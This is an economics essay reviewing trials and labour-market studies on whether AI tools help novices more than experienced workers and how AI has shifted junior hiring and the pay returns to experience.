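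Knowing when to take over from an agent is a partly new skill. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment at Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao that randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an agent on routine chats, while 345 colleagues handled all their chats themselves. The agent shortened chats, but customers rated them much lower. Supervisors preserved the quality of service when the agent met a technical problem it couldn't solve. They did worse when software alerted them that a customer was already frustrated, partly because they then put in less effort. Stepping in earlier, on their own judgement, limited the damage. Good customer-service workers have always noticed annoyance early, but they now have to do so while an agent handles the chat.

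In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic (2026) asked what share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own. People with at least 15 years of experience gave an estimate about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents mostly named work that needs judgement and knowledge of the situation. The experienced workers may be right, because senior jobs contain more of this work and experts notice mistakes that beginners miss. But people who have tried AI on fewer tasks could also give a lower estimate.

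### Trials in which novices gained most

The best-known evidence that AI favours novices comes from *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, first circulated in 2023. They studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave some of them an AI assistant earlier than others. The assistant suggested replies and had learned from the conversations of the firm's most successful workers. According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), productivity rose by 14 to 15 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices. The most experienced workers gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant did about as well as those with more than six months' experience without it.

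Programmers showed a similar pattern. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) recounts an early experiment with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. People with the tool finished a task 55.8 percent faster, and the less experienced gained more. In later field experiments by Cui and colleagues, output rose 26 percent on average, with larger gains for programmers who had spent less time at their firm.

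In an experiment reported in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), AI removed the advantage that experience gave people preparing for a negotiation. Some participants read a case without help and others used one of three AI tools. Without AI, people with more negotiating experience prepared better. With any of the tools, experience no longer predicted the quality of preparation, and people who had never negotiated identified about as much of the case as those who had. The researchers didn't specifically recruit professional negotiators, so the result may not extend to people with decades of practice.

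Other trials point the opposite way. To explain both sets of results, *Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger users when it supplies expertise the weaker ones lack, or when its output on the task is reliably good, but widens the gap or does harm when users have to decide which of its advice to accept. Management consultants using AI performed more alike on tasks the model could do well. On a task beyond its ability, they were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Kenyan entrepreneurs who received open-ended business advice from AI also had to choose what to act on, and those whose businesses were already doing well benefited more.

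This explanation also fits the Claude Code results, since people directing an agent have to decide what to ask for and whether the result is right. Better models should let novices accept more answers without checking them, but people also give better models more ambitious work. In Anthropic's data, the estimated value of the average Claude Code session rose 27 percent in seven months. Judgement may therefore remain useful even if most of last year's tasks no longer require it.

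### Experienced programmers who worked more slowly

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that 16 programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected to save time and still thought afterwards that they had.

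The trial had no novices for comparison, so it can't show that experience caused the slowdown. Programmers did lose more time on the kinds of tasks they already knew well. Old habits could explain this. Another possible explanation is that AI had little to add when programmers already knew what to do, so the effort they put into writing instructions and checking the output was mostly wasted.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Joel Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

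| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19 percent | +2 to +39 |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | −18 percent | −38 to +9 |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | −4 percent | −15 to +9 |

The returning programmers presumably knew their trade as well as before. If they went from losing time to saving it, their expertise wasn't a lasting obstacle, and the change came from better tools or more practice with them. The estimates are too uncertain to establish this, and METR thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI even for pay, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed held back some tasks to avoid doing them unaided.

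Individuals seem to differ in how much they gain from AI, but perhaps less than their own accounts suggest. In a reanalysis of the later data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated an average speedup of 6 percent, and 25 percent for the programmer who gained most. By contrast, the median respondent in METR's (2026) survey reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew how much people had overestimated their gains before, reported the smallest increase in the value of their work of any group in the survey. Trials that time people's work therefore give much better evidence than surveys do of whether novices or experts gain more.

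### Less to unlearn or more to borrow

Novices' larger gains are consistent with the vintage argument, which implies that experts must abandon old routines. But novices would also gain more if the assistant supplied what people used to learn from experience. Experts would then gain little because they already know what the assistant provides, and they would have nothing to unlearn.

If routines hold experts back, novices may overtake them, but experts should catch up once they have formed new habits, so retraining would help. If AI instead gives novices the benefit of experience, they will draw closer to experts, but there is no reason to expect them to overtake experts. More practice with the tool won't give experts the same gain, and retraining them would achieve little.

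A customer-support firm could test these two explanations by building two versions of its assistant with the same screen and workflow. One would include answers from the firm's best workers, and the other would only search documents and tidy up wording. The firm would randomly assign novices and experts to the versions. If novices gain more because the assistant supplies experience they lack, most of their extra gain should disappear in the version without expert answers. If experts gain less because they have to unlearn old habits, they should gain less than novices even with that version, until they get used to it.

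Experts and novices also differ in age, ability and position, so the firm should vary experience with the old routine too. Before introducing the assistant, it could spend a month teaching half of its new recruits the old routine and the other half about its products. If old habits get in the way, the recruits who learned the routine should gain less from the assistant. This comparison would hold age and total training constant, which none of the trials described here does.

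Until someone runs such an experiment, the customer-support results better fit the explanation that novices borrow experience through the assistant. It contained the best workers' answers, and novices who had it came to resemble more experienced colleagues. Workers who had used it also retained some of that knowledge, since they remained more productive during outages than they had been before they got it.

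Other people may use AI without learning much. Huxiu's Chinese article *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* ("Is your life better now that you have AI?", 2026) reports on an Anthropic survey of 2,192 Claude users and a follow-up with 624 of them six months later. In the follow-up, 25 percent of those aged 18 to 24 said their skills had declined, compared with 7 percent of those aged 45 and over. These are people's impressions rather than test results. If they are accurate, some young workers are relying on AI instead of building up experience, and they would struggle more than older colleagues when the AI is wrong.

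### How quickly skill with AI goes out of date

People who have used AI for longer get better results, even though operating it might seem to require hardly any new skill. AI takes instructions in ordinary language, and the gap between programmers and other users of Claude Code is small. In a week of conversations from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points after also allowing for the model, the country and the type of use.

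Some or all of this difference could arise without any learning, because less successful users may be more likely to quit. Suppose half of new users succeed 60 percent of the time and the other half succeed 40 percent of the time. If half of the less successful group gives up, the average success rate among those who remain is 53 percent, compared with 50 percent among newcomers. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and also that early adopters may be more technical. Following the same people from their first day would be a better test.

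A much smaller study of robotics engineers gives more direct evidence of learning. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers worked on realistic tasks with and without an agent on two separate days. The agent didn't help them finish more tasks, work faster or produce software that functioned better, and their inexperience with agents was a major reason. By the second day, the agent-assisted code was closer to the unassisted code in quality and readability, but most of the gap in functionality remained.

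Experience with one AI system may not help much with the next. Within a year, Claude users moved from mostly holding conversations to increasingly giving agents long tasks. In Anthropic's June data, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single instruction. Someone good at improving a draft over 13 rounds still has to learn to specify the whole job at the start. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) studied regular users of Copilot-style tools who tried agents. The agents saved them effort, but making sure users understood what the agents were doing remained a challenge.

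The models also improve quickly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which participants tried to make a program run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A newcomer with the latest model may therefore outperform a practised user of an older one. But the practised user can switch models too, and would then lose their lead only to the extent that their skill doesn't transfer to the new model.

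The calculation used for Lockheed's fading experience also shows how fast an early starter's lead with AI could shrink. If a person's skill with AI kept 90 percent of its value each month (an invented figure), someone who practised steadily would have 1 − 0.9^n of the maximum possible skill after n months. The table compares a newcomer with someone who started two years earlier.

| Months since the newcomer started | Newcomer's skill | Early adopter's skill |
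|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47 percent | 96 percent |
| 12 | 72 percent | 98 percent |
| 24 | 92 percent | 99 percent |

The early adopter is far ahead for the first six months but has almost no lead after two years. The true rate at which experience loses value probably differs by skill. Knowing which mistakes a particular model makes may be useless after the next release, but the habit of stating clearly what finished work should look like will probably stay useful much longer.

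If AI skills become outdated quickly, the number of years a worker has left to work matters less in deciding whether to learn them. If 20 hours of practice save two hours a week, the worker recovers that time in ten weeks, and the benefits may be gone in a year or two anyway. A 60-year-old with five years left to work then has almost as much reason to learn as a 30-year-old. However, both have to keep relearning, and slower learners need extra time at every round.

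### Junior advisers and older applicants

Senior workers could avoid some of this effort by learning from younger colleagues who already use AI. Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*, question how well that works. In mid-2023 they interviewed 78 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group who had just used GPT-4 in an experiment. The juniors suggested ways to deal with the risks that might worry their managers, but much of their advice showed a poor understanding of what the technology could do. They also focused more on changing how people worked on individual projects than on how the firm or the supplier could change the system.

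The interviews show what juniors would have recommended, but not whether seniors who followed the advice did worse. Junior consultants today have had much more practice with AI than those who had just started using GPT-4. But if models and working methods keep changing, juniors may again be advising on systems they have barely used. They won't learn where AI makes serious mistakes in a client's business just by being young and willing to experiment, and a senior colleague may be better able to find out.

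Recruiters can rarely observe how well applicants work with AI, so they guess from age and CVs. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, tested this with 1,725 people who had hiring experience. In 2025, participants made about 22,000 choices between pairs of invented applicants for jobs as office assistants, graphic designers or software engineers. Some pairs matched a candidate of about 60 with one of about 32. If age made no difference, each would have had a 50 percent chance of an interview. Without AI skills, the older candidate's chance was about 30 percent for designers, 35 percent for office assistants and 38 percent for engineers.

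Listing AI skills removed some or all of this penalty. Company and university certificates raised the chance to roughly 50 percent for older engineers and office assistants, but helped older designers less. For older engineers, claiming AI skills without a certificate worked at least as well as having one. Recruiters who often used AI rewarded these skills more.

The researchers gave the older and younger office assistants similar amounts of relevant experience and built the other profiles in the same way. Long practice with old methods therefore can't explain the penalty, which reflects what recruiters assume about age. Stephany and colleagues suggest that recruiters see older workers as technologically out of date and expect them to leave sooner.

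In these pairs, only the older candidate could list AI skills, so the experiment doesn't show that AI skills would remove the age penalty when the younger candidate lists them too. Since recruiters readily accepted unverified claims, many applicants of all ages have reason to make them, and the advantage may fade as more of them do so.

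## Whether AI has raised or lowered the value of experience

Since late 2022, American employers have hired fewer young workers for the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers in those jobs has held up. This is not what we would expect if AI made old skills obsolete, since employers should then be keener to hire people who never learned them. In exposed jobs, the first years of experience now add more to pay than they used to, but years late in a career add less.

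### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll provider. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure, based on GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could speed up each task.

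Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been had it also grown by 10 percent. In the July 2025 data, this shortfall was 15 percent.

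Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so these records show no general loss of jobs to AI. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The first column of figures below gives employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. The other two columns come from a separate calculation based on Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. They give the percentage change in employment associated with one standard deviation more use of AI to do tasks for people (automation) or to help people do them (complementary use). An asterisk marks statistically significant estimates at the 5 percent level.

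| Age | Most exposed minus least exposed | More automation | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9* | −9.8* | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −3.6* | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −0.6 | +1.5 |

Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, and this association weakens steadily with age. Using AI to complement one's own work is associated with employment growth mainly among workers over 40.

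The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers left exposed jobs less often than before. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, although the records omit bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

Here the incumbents keep their jobs, while newcomers, who have nothing to unlearn, struggle. This doesn't look like obsolescence, which would harm people who already have the old skill. A new graduate may have no old habits and still not get a job if AI does the work the employer would have hired them to do. The first three premises of the argument about younger workers could therefore be true even if its conclusion about their job prospects is false.

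### Firms that adopted AI

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so a comparison between firms is a useful check. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms using LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements, which cover about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. A firm counts as an adopter once it has advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up only 3.7 percent of the firms in the sample but about 16 percent of employment.

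Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed similar paths at firms that later adopted AI and firms that didn't. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower than at other firms. Senior employment showed no break. Comparing junior with senior jobs inside the same firm gives much the same result, so the decline can't be explained by something that affects a whole firm equally, such as a fall in sales. As in the payroll data, slower hiring explains most of the decline.

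"Junior" here refers to the level of the job, so a 45-year-old who changes career and starts in an entry-level role counts as junior. The study is therefore a better guide to the value of experience than one that sorts people by age.

After 2023, tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, with no similar change for senior ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger use this to explain how AI can help novices most in trials and still reduce demand for them. Suppose a law firm has ten juniors who spend 40 percent of their time reviewing documents. AI takes over the review and makes the juniors 20 percent faster at everything else. The remaining work, which used to take six juniors, now takes five. The firm will need fewer than ten juniors unless it wins more business or gives them work that seniors used to do. The researchers found little sign of senior tasks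 moving to juniors.

Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, which is surprisingly early because few firms could have automated much by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over, since it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them later. If firms overestimated what AI could do, or how soon, some of the lost hiring may return.

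### Interest rates, the pandemic and other explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Occupations exposed to AI had also done unusually well during the pandemic, so a decline afterwards might only be a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several such explanations by controlling for other characteristics of occupations. The table shows how this changes the estimate for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

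| Characteristics taken into account | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Allowing for interest rates makes almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. But the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no evidence that junior employment at firms adopting AI responds unusually strongly to monetary policy.

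The pandemic explains only part of the decline. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by around November 2022, reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came later and took relative employment well below its 2018–19 level.

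This is a good reply to the claim that a boom simply ended, but a weaker one to the objection that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, because whatever was causing that may have continued. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that they can't treat the gap as an effect of AI because of these earlier trends. But the gap remains when they leave out computer occupations or technology firms, so overhiring by technology companies isn't the only cause.

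Education is the most serious complication. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, and in a second sample of firms the remaining gap can't be distinguished from zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt new graduates' prospects. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't separate these explanations, and they offer little basis for comparison because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35 percent graduates.

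The 19 percent shortfall shouldn't be read as a national figure either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points at ADP's firms but only 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The overall difference between the sources comes mainly from education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the more exposed occupations.

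Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also find that employment fell with AI exposure only among younger workers, and conclude that this could have affected the overall unemployment rate only slightly. Young workers' difficulties in exposed office jobs seem real, and AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody has measured how large a part.

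### The return to experience across occupations

If employers now want experience more than before, they should also pay more for it. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis looks for this in 205 occupations. He calculates each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds entry-level pay. The median premium is 40 percent. It is under 10 percent for fast-food cooks and over 100 percent for lawyers.

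AI exposure has no overall relationship with wage growth since 2022, but the relationship varies with an occupation's experience premium, the extra pay that experienced workers earn. In an occupation with no premium, one standard deviation more AI exposure is associated with wage growth about 0.28 percentage points lower. At a 40 percent premium, exposure makes no clear difference, and in the occupations with the highest premiums, the same increase is associated with growth about 0.2 points higher. Davis concludes that returns to experience are rising in exposed occupations.

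This conclusion needs more evidence, because the analysis compares occupations rather than experienced and inexperienced people within them. Slower hiring of juniors could produce the same pattern without anyone getting a raise. In an office with five juniors on $50,000 and five seniors on $70,000, average pay is $60,000. If one junior leaves and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $61,100. This effect grows with the experience premium and disappears in occupations that have no premium.

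### A wage equation with a vintage component

Separating the two possibilities requires data on individuals' pay and experience. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, the economists Eduardo Levy Yeyati, Darío Judzik and Juan Ignacio Barbiero use such data, and their model includes a part of experience that is specific to one vintage of technology. In their model, the logarithm of a worker's wage is

ln w = a + ln F(Z, T) − Ω × q(X).

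Z is codified knowledge, which is what the worker learned at school plus what AI supplies. T is knowledge gained through practice that stays useful when the technology changes, and it grows with X, the worker's years of experience. F combines Z and T into output. The last term is the vintage component, in which q(X) is know-how tied to the way people worked before AI and Ω is the fraction of its value that AI has destroyed. The term a covers everything else that affects pay in the occupation.

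One more year of experience then raises log pay by

θ × g(X) − Ω × q′(X),

where g(X) is the proportion by which that year increases T, θ is the percentage by which output rises when T rises by 1 percent, and q′(X) is the old know-how that the year adds. When AI improves, the return to a year of experience changes by

(change in θ) × g(X) − (change in Ω) × q′(X).

The first part is complementarity. If AI makes codified knowledge plentiful and the job requires both codified and practical knowledge, practical knowledge becomes the bottleneck and θ rises. The researchers assume this rather than test it. The second part is obsolescence.

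In a hypothetical example, AI raises θ from 0.40 to 0.45. Another year at work adds 8 percent to a newcomer's practical knowledge but only 2 percent to a veteran's, because people learn fastest at the start. Complementarity then raises the return to that year by 0.4 percentage points for the newcomer and 0.1 for the veteran. If obsolescence lowers the return by 0.2 points for both, it rises overall by 0.2 points for the newcomer and falls by 0.1 for the veteran. AI can therefore make early experience more valuable and late experience less valuable in the same occupation.

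The equation also implies that a year of schooling should pay less, because AI substitutes for what people learn in school. This holds even if codified and practical knowledge aren't complements.

### How the returns changed after ChatGPT

To test these predictions, the researchers use American wage data from January 2018 to June 2026. They compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI (such as software developers, accountants and secretaries) with the least exposed quarter (such as truck drivers, waiters and construction labourers). Their index of exposure predates ChatGPT. They estimate how much more the returns to schooling and experience changed after November 2022 in the most exposed quarter than in the least exposed. The results are in log points, each equal to about 1 percent for changes this small.

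The return to a year of schooling in exposed occupations fell by 0.55 log points, from about 7.5. The return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people with three years of potential experience, showed no significant change at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 at twenty-five. The change turns from positive to negative at 18.1 years.

These figures describe the slope of the pay curve, or how much one more year of experience adds to pay. A rise of 0.26 at three years means that the pay gap between people with three and four years' experience grew by about 0.26 percentage points, not that people with three years' experience got a 0.26 percent raise. To find out which experience groups gained relative to others, we have to add up the changes from the start of a career.

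The researchers' main specification makes the change in slope a straight line. The line through their estimates is about 0.312 − 0.0172X, and adding it up from zero to X years gives

0.312X − 0.0086X².

| Years of potential experience | Change in the return to one more year | Change in pay relative to a complete beginner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.31 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.23 | +1.3 |
| 10 | +0.14 | +2.3 |
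| 18 | 0.00 | +2.8 |
| 25 | −0.12 | +2.4 |
| 36 | −0.31 | +0.1 |
| 40 | −0.38 | −1.3 |

Complete beginners therefore lost ground to everyone with up to about 36 years' experience and gained only on people close to the end of their careers. They lost the most, about 2.8 percent, to people with around 18 years' experience, who would be about 40 if they had a four-year degree. Workers with 25 years' experience lost ground to those with 18 but still gained on beginners, even though the return to another year of experience had fallen for workers with 25 years.

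*Practice Makes Perfect* describes the pay curve as rotating in favour of less experienced workers. That is true of what they can expect to gain from their next year of work, but not of their current pay. The steeper curve benefits today's beginners only if it lasts long enough for them to gain experience.

Graduates in exposed occupations also did worse overall. A worker with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience earned about 3.2 log points less than if their pay had followed the pattern in the less exposed group. Combined with the calculation above, this implies a loss of about 5.9 log points for a graduate with no experience and 3.1 for one with 18 years of experience. Mid-career graduates therefore appear to have lost pay too, though less than other graduates.

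### How firm the pay results are

There is no sign that the returns to schooling and early experience were diverging between the two groups of occupations before ChatGPT. When the researchers test a false date for the shock, January 2020, they find no effect. Leaving out computer occupations, or letting every occupation have its own initial returns to schooling and experience, barely changes the results.

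The late-career decline is less certain. The return at 25 years may already have been changing before ChatGPT (p = 0.06). With a more flexible curve, the change at 25 years is close to zero and becomes clearly negative only at 30 to 35 years. The crossing points of 18 and 36 years are therefore approximate, and workers may keep gaining relative to beginners for longer than the table suggests.

The early-career increase depends on how the researchers measure AI exposure. When they use a task-based index from the same source as the payroll study's index, the change at three years of experience drops from 0.26 to 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the change at 25 years is still −0.09. When the changes on that measure are added up, beginners' largest loss is about 0.5 percent, relative to people with around 12 years' experience, and they gain relative to anyone with more than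 about 24 years. These results are closer to the payroll records, in which pay trends hardly differed by age or exposure.

Wage data also exclude people without jobs, such as graduates who can't find work. If employers hire fewer beginners and pick the best of them, beginners' average pay rises, which would hide some of their losses.

The late-career decline is the most relevant result for the vintage argument, because obsolescence would produce one. But the researchers observe only the net effect of complementarity and obsolescence. They also use potential experience, which rises one for one with age among people with the same schooling. The decline could therefore reflect a short career horizon or lower use of AI among people in their fifties, even if what they know has lost no value.

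### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Davis and *Practice Makes Perfect* explain the advantage of experience in roughly the same way. AI learned mainly from written material, so it can cheaply supply codified knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which client is about to leave, and AI makes that knowledge more useful by handling the rest of the work.

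Davis adds that a task can be the hardest part of one person's job and the easiest part of another's. Looking up case law may be the most skilled thing a new lawyer does, but it takes a partner's time away from advising clients. If AI does the research, firms lose their main reason to hire the new lawyer, while the partner gains time for better-paid work.

To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues score occupations on codified knowledge, which they infer mainly from the education a job requires, and on tacit knowledge, which they infer mainly from the required experience and on-the-job training. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, but this pattern isn't significant once they control for education, which is unsurprising since the codified-knowledge score is based mostly on education. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations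 with more tacit knowledge, and this result holds with the same control.

Tacit knowledge does not always transfer to a new technology, however. The German turner's touch with a hand-fed tool and feel for how steel cuts were both largely tacit, but only the feel for steel stayed useful on computer-controlled machines. This is why the wage equation divides knowledge gained through practice between T and q(X). The explanation based on codified and tacit knowledge identifies skills that AI can't easily supply, but those skills may still lose their value if nobody needs them any more.

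The boundary between codified and tacit knowledge can also shift. The customer-support assistant that helped novices most was trained on conversations of the firm's best workers, so it passed on some of their tacit knowledge. If AI systems get better at this, experienced workers' advantage could shrink.

### Where the next experts learn

Kenneth Arrow wrote that learning "can only take place through the attempt to solve a problem", and Bove (2026) applies this to the loss of entry-level work. If AI solves the problems juniors used to practise on, the economy may have fewer experts in twenty years, just when expertise is worth more.

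Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, works out when this would happen. In the model, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. A novice does routine tasks for one expert and ends up as skilled as that expert. Each expert needs several novices, so the best experts pass their skill on to several successors, which makes the economy grow.

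Fewer junior jobs would mean fewer people learning, but Ide shows that automation can also make the next generation less skilled when the number of junior jobs stays the same. Suppose the best expert in a town has a skill level of 100 and employs four novices, while a weaker expert, with a level of 60, can't hire any. Automation then lets the best expert manage with three, and the fourth goes to work for the weaker one. Output rises at once because both experts are now producing. But if novices reach the level of the expert they work for, the next generation's average skill is 90 instead of 100, and its members will go on to train others.

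The novices would like to prevent this. Working for the best expert would raise their later pay, so they might be willing to work for nothing or even pay for the place. But they have no savings, and they can't borrow because a bank can't repossess skill if they default. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. The outcome is therefore wasteful in Ide's model, whereas in Chari and Hopenhayn's model young workers who accept low pay to learn make an efficient choice.

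AI could also have the opposite effect. If it saves the best expert enough time to run two projects with three novices each, six people learn from them instead of four. Ide thinks the evidence so far fits displacement better than expansion, but acknowledges that there is hardly any direct evidence on whether AI has changed whom novices work for. The payroll and LinkedIn studies count junior jobs without recording who trains the people in them.

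### The case that younger workers will win later

New technology has usually been better for young workers than these results suggest. Bloomberg's *Younger Workers Will Win the AI Economy* (2025), an essay, argues that no economic rule makes young workers the main losers from a new technology and that the reverse is often true. According to MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*, which reports research by the economist David Autor and colleagues, new kinds of work in the United States since the Second World War have benefited college graduates under 30 more than anyone else. New kinds of work take time to appear, so data from the first three and a half years after ChatGPT would include few of them. Kogan and colleagues also project that AI will harm incumbent workers more through skill displacement than through automation.

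*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models how AI could reduce the advantage of experience. In the model, AI makes tasks easier as well as faster, so less skilled people can compete for jobs they previously lacked the skills for. In a scenario of moderate progress, the ratio of high earners' wages to low earners' wages falls by 24 percent and the returns to skill decline. Among people already working, the gains vary most for older workers, because some of them happen to have skills that suit the new jobs and others don't. The model is about skill rather than age, though, so a highly educated beginner could still do badly in it.

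*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models a firm in which demand for juniors falls and then recovers. AI initially takes over codified tasks, which are mostly juniors' work. As it improves, it also covers more of what only seniors could do, and the firm gives those tasks to juniors who use AI and cost about a third as much as seniors. In the main scenario, the number of juniors is lowest in 2027, and their share of the workforce then rises from 58 to 66 percent by 2035. The dates depend on how fast AI absorbs senior workers' judgement, which Catrinescu says nobody has measured.

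Even in this model, younger workers don't clearly benefit, because although they have jobs, fewer of them get the practice that would make them experts. Experienced workers may also lose skill. Catrinescu cites a study of four Polish endoscopy centres, where the share of patients in whom doctors working without AI found growths fell from 28 percent to 22 percent after the centres introduced an AI detection system.

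Researchers will need to track both pay and employment to find out which side is right, since either can be misleading by itself. If firms hire few beginners now, people with ten years' experience will be scarce in the mid-2030s. Their pay could rise for that reason alone, even if AI had made experience less useful. If AI is reducing the value of experience, hiring of beginners in jobs exposed to AI should recover, and the pay gap between them and mid-career workers should narrow. If experience keeps its higher value, the gap should stay wide and beginners should continue to struggle to find work. If their difficulty was mostly due to a weak market for new hires, their prospects should improve when overall hiring picks up, with no lasting change in the extra pay that experience brings.

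Testing Ide's concern would require a longer-term comparison of people who started work in 2023–2026 with earlier cohorts at the same point in their careers. If the recent starters earn less after ten years than earlier cohorts did, and those who trained under weaker mentors or at less productive firms do worst, then the loss of good junior jobs has reduced expertise. The study would need records that follow individuals across employers and show when they entered the occupation, who supervised them and how they used AI. The ADP records come closest in size and in how quickly they become available, but they don't identify firms, so researchers can't yet match them to data on which firms adopted AI.
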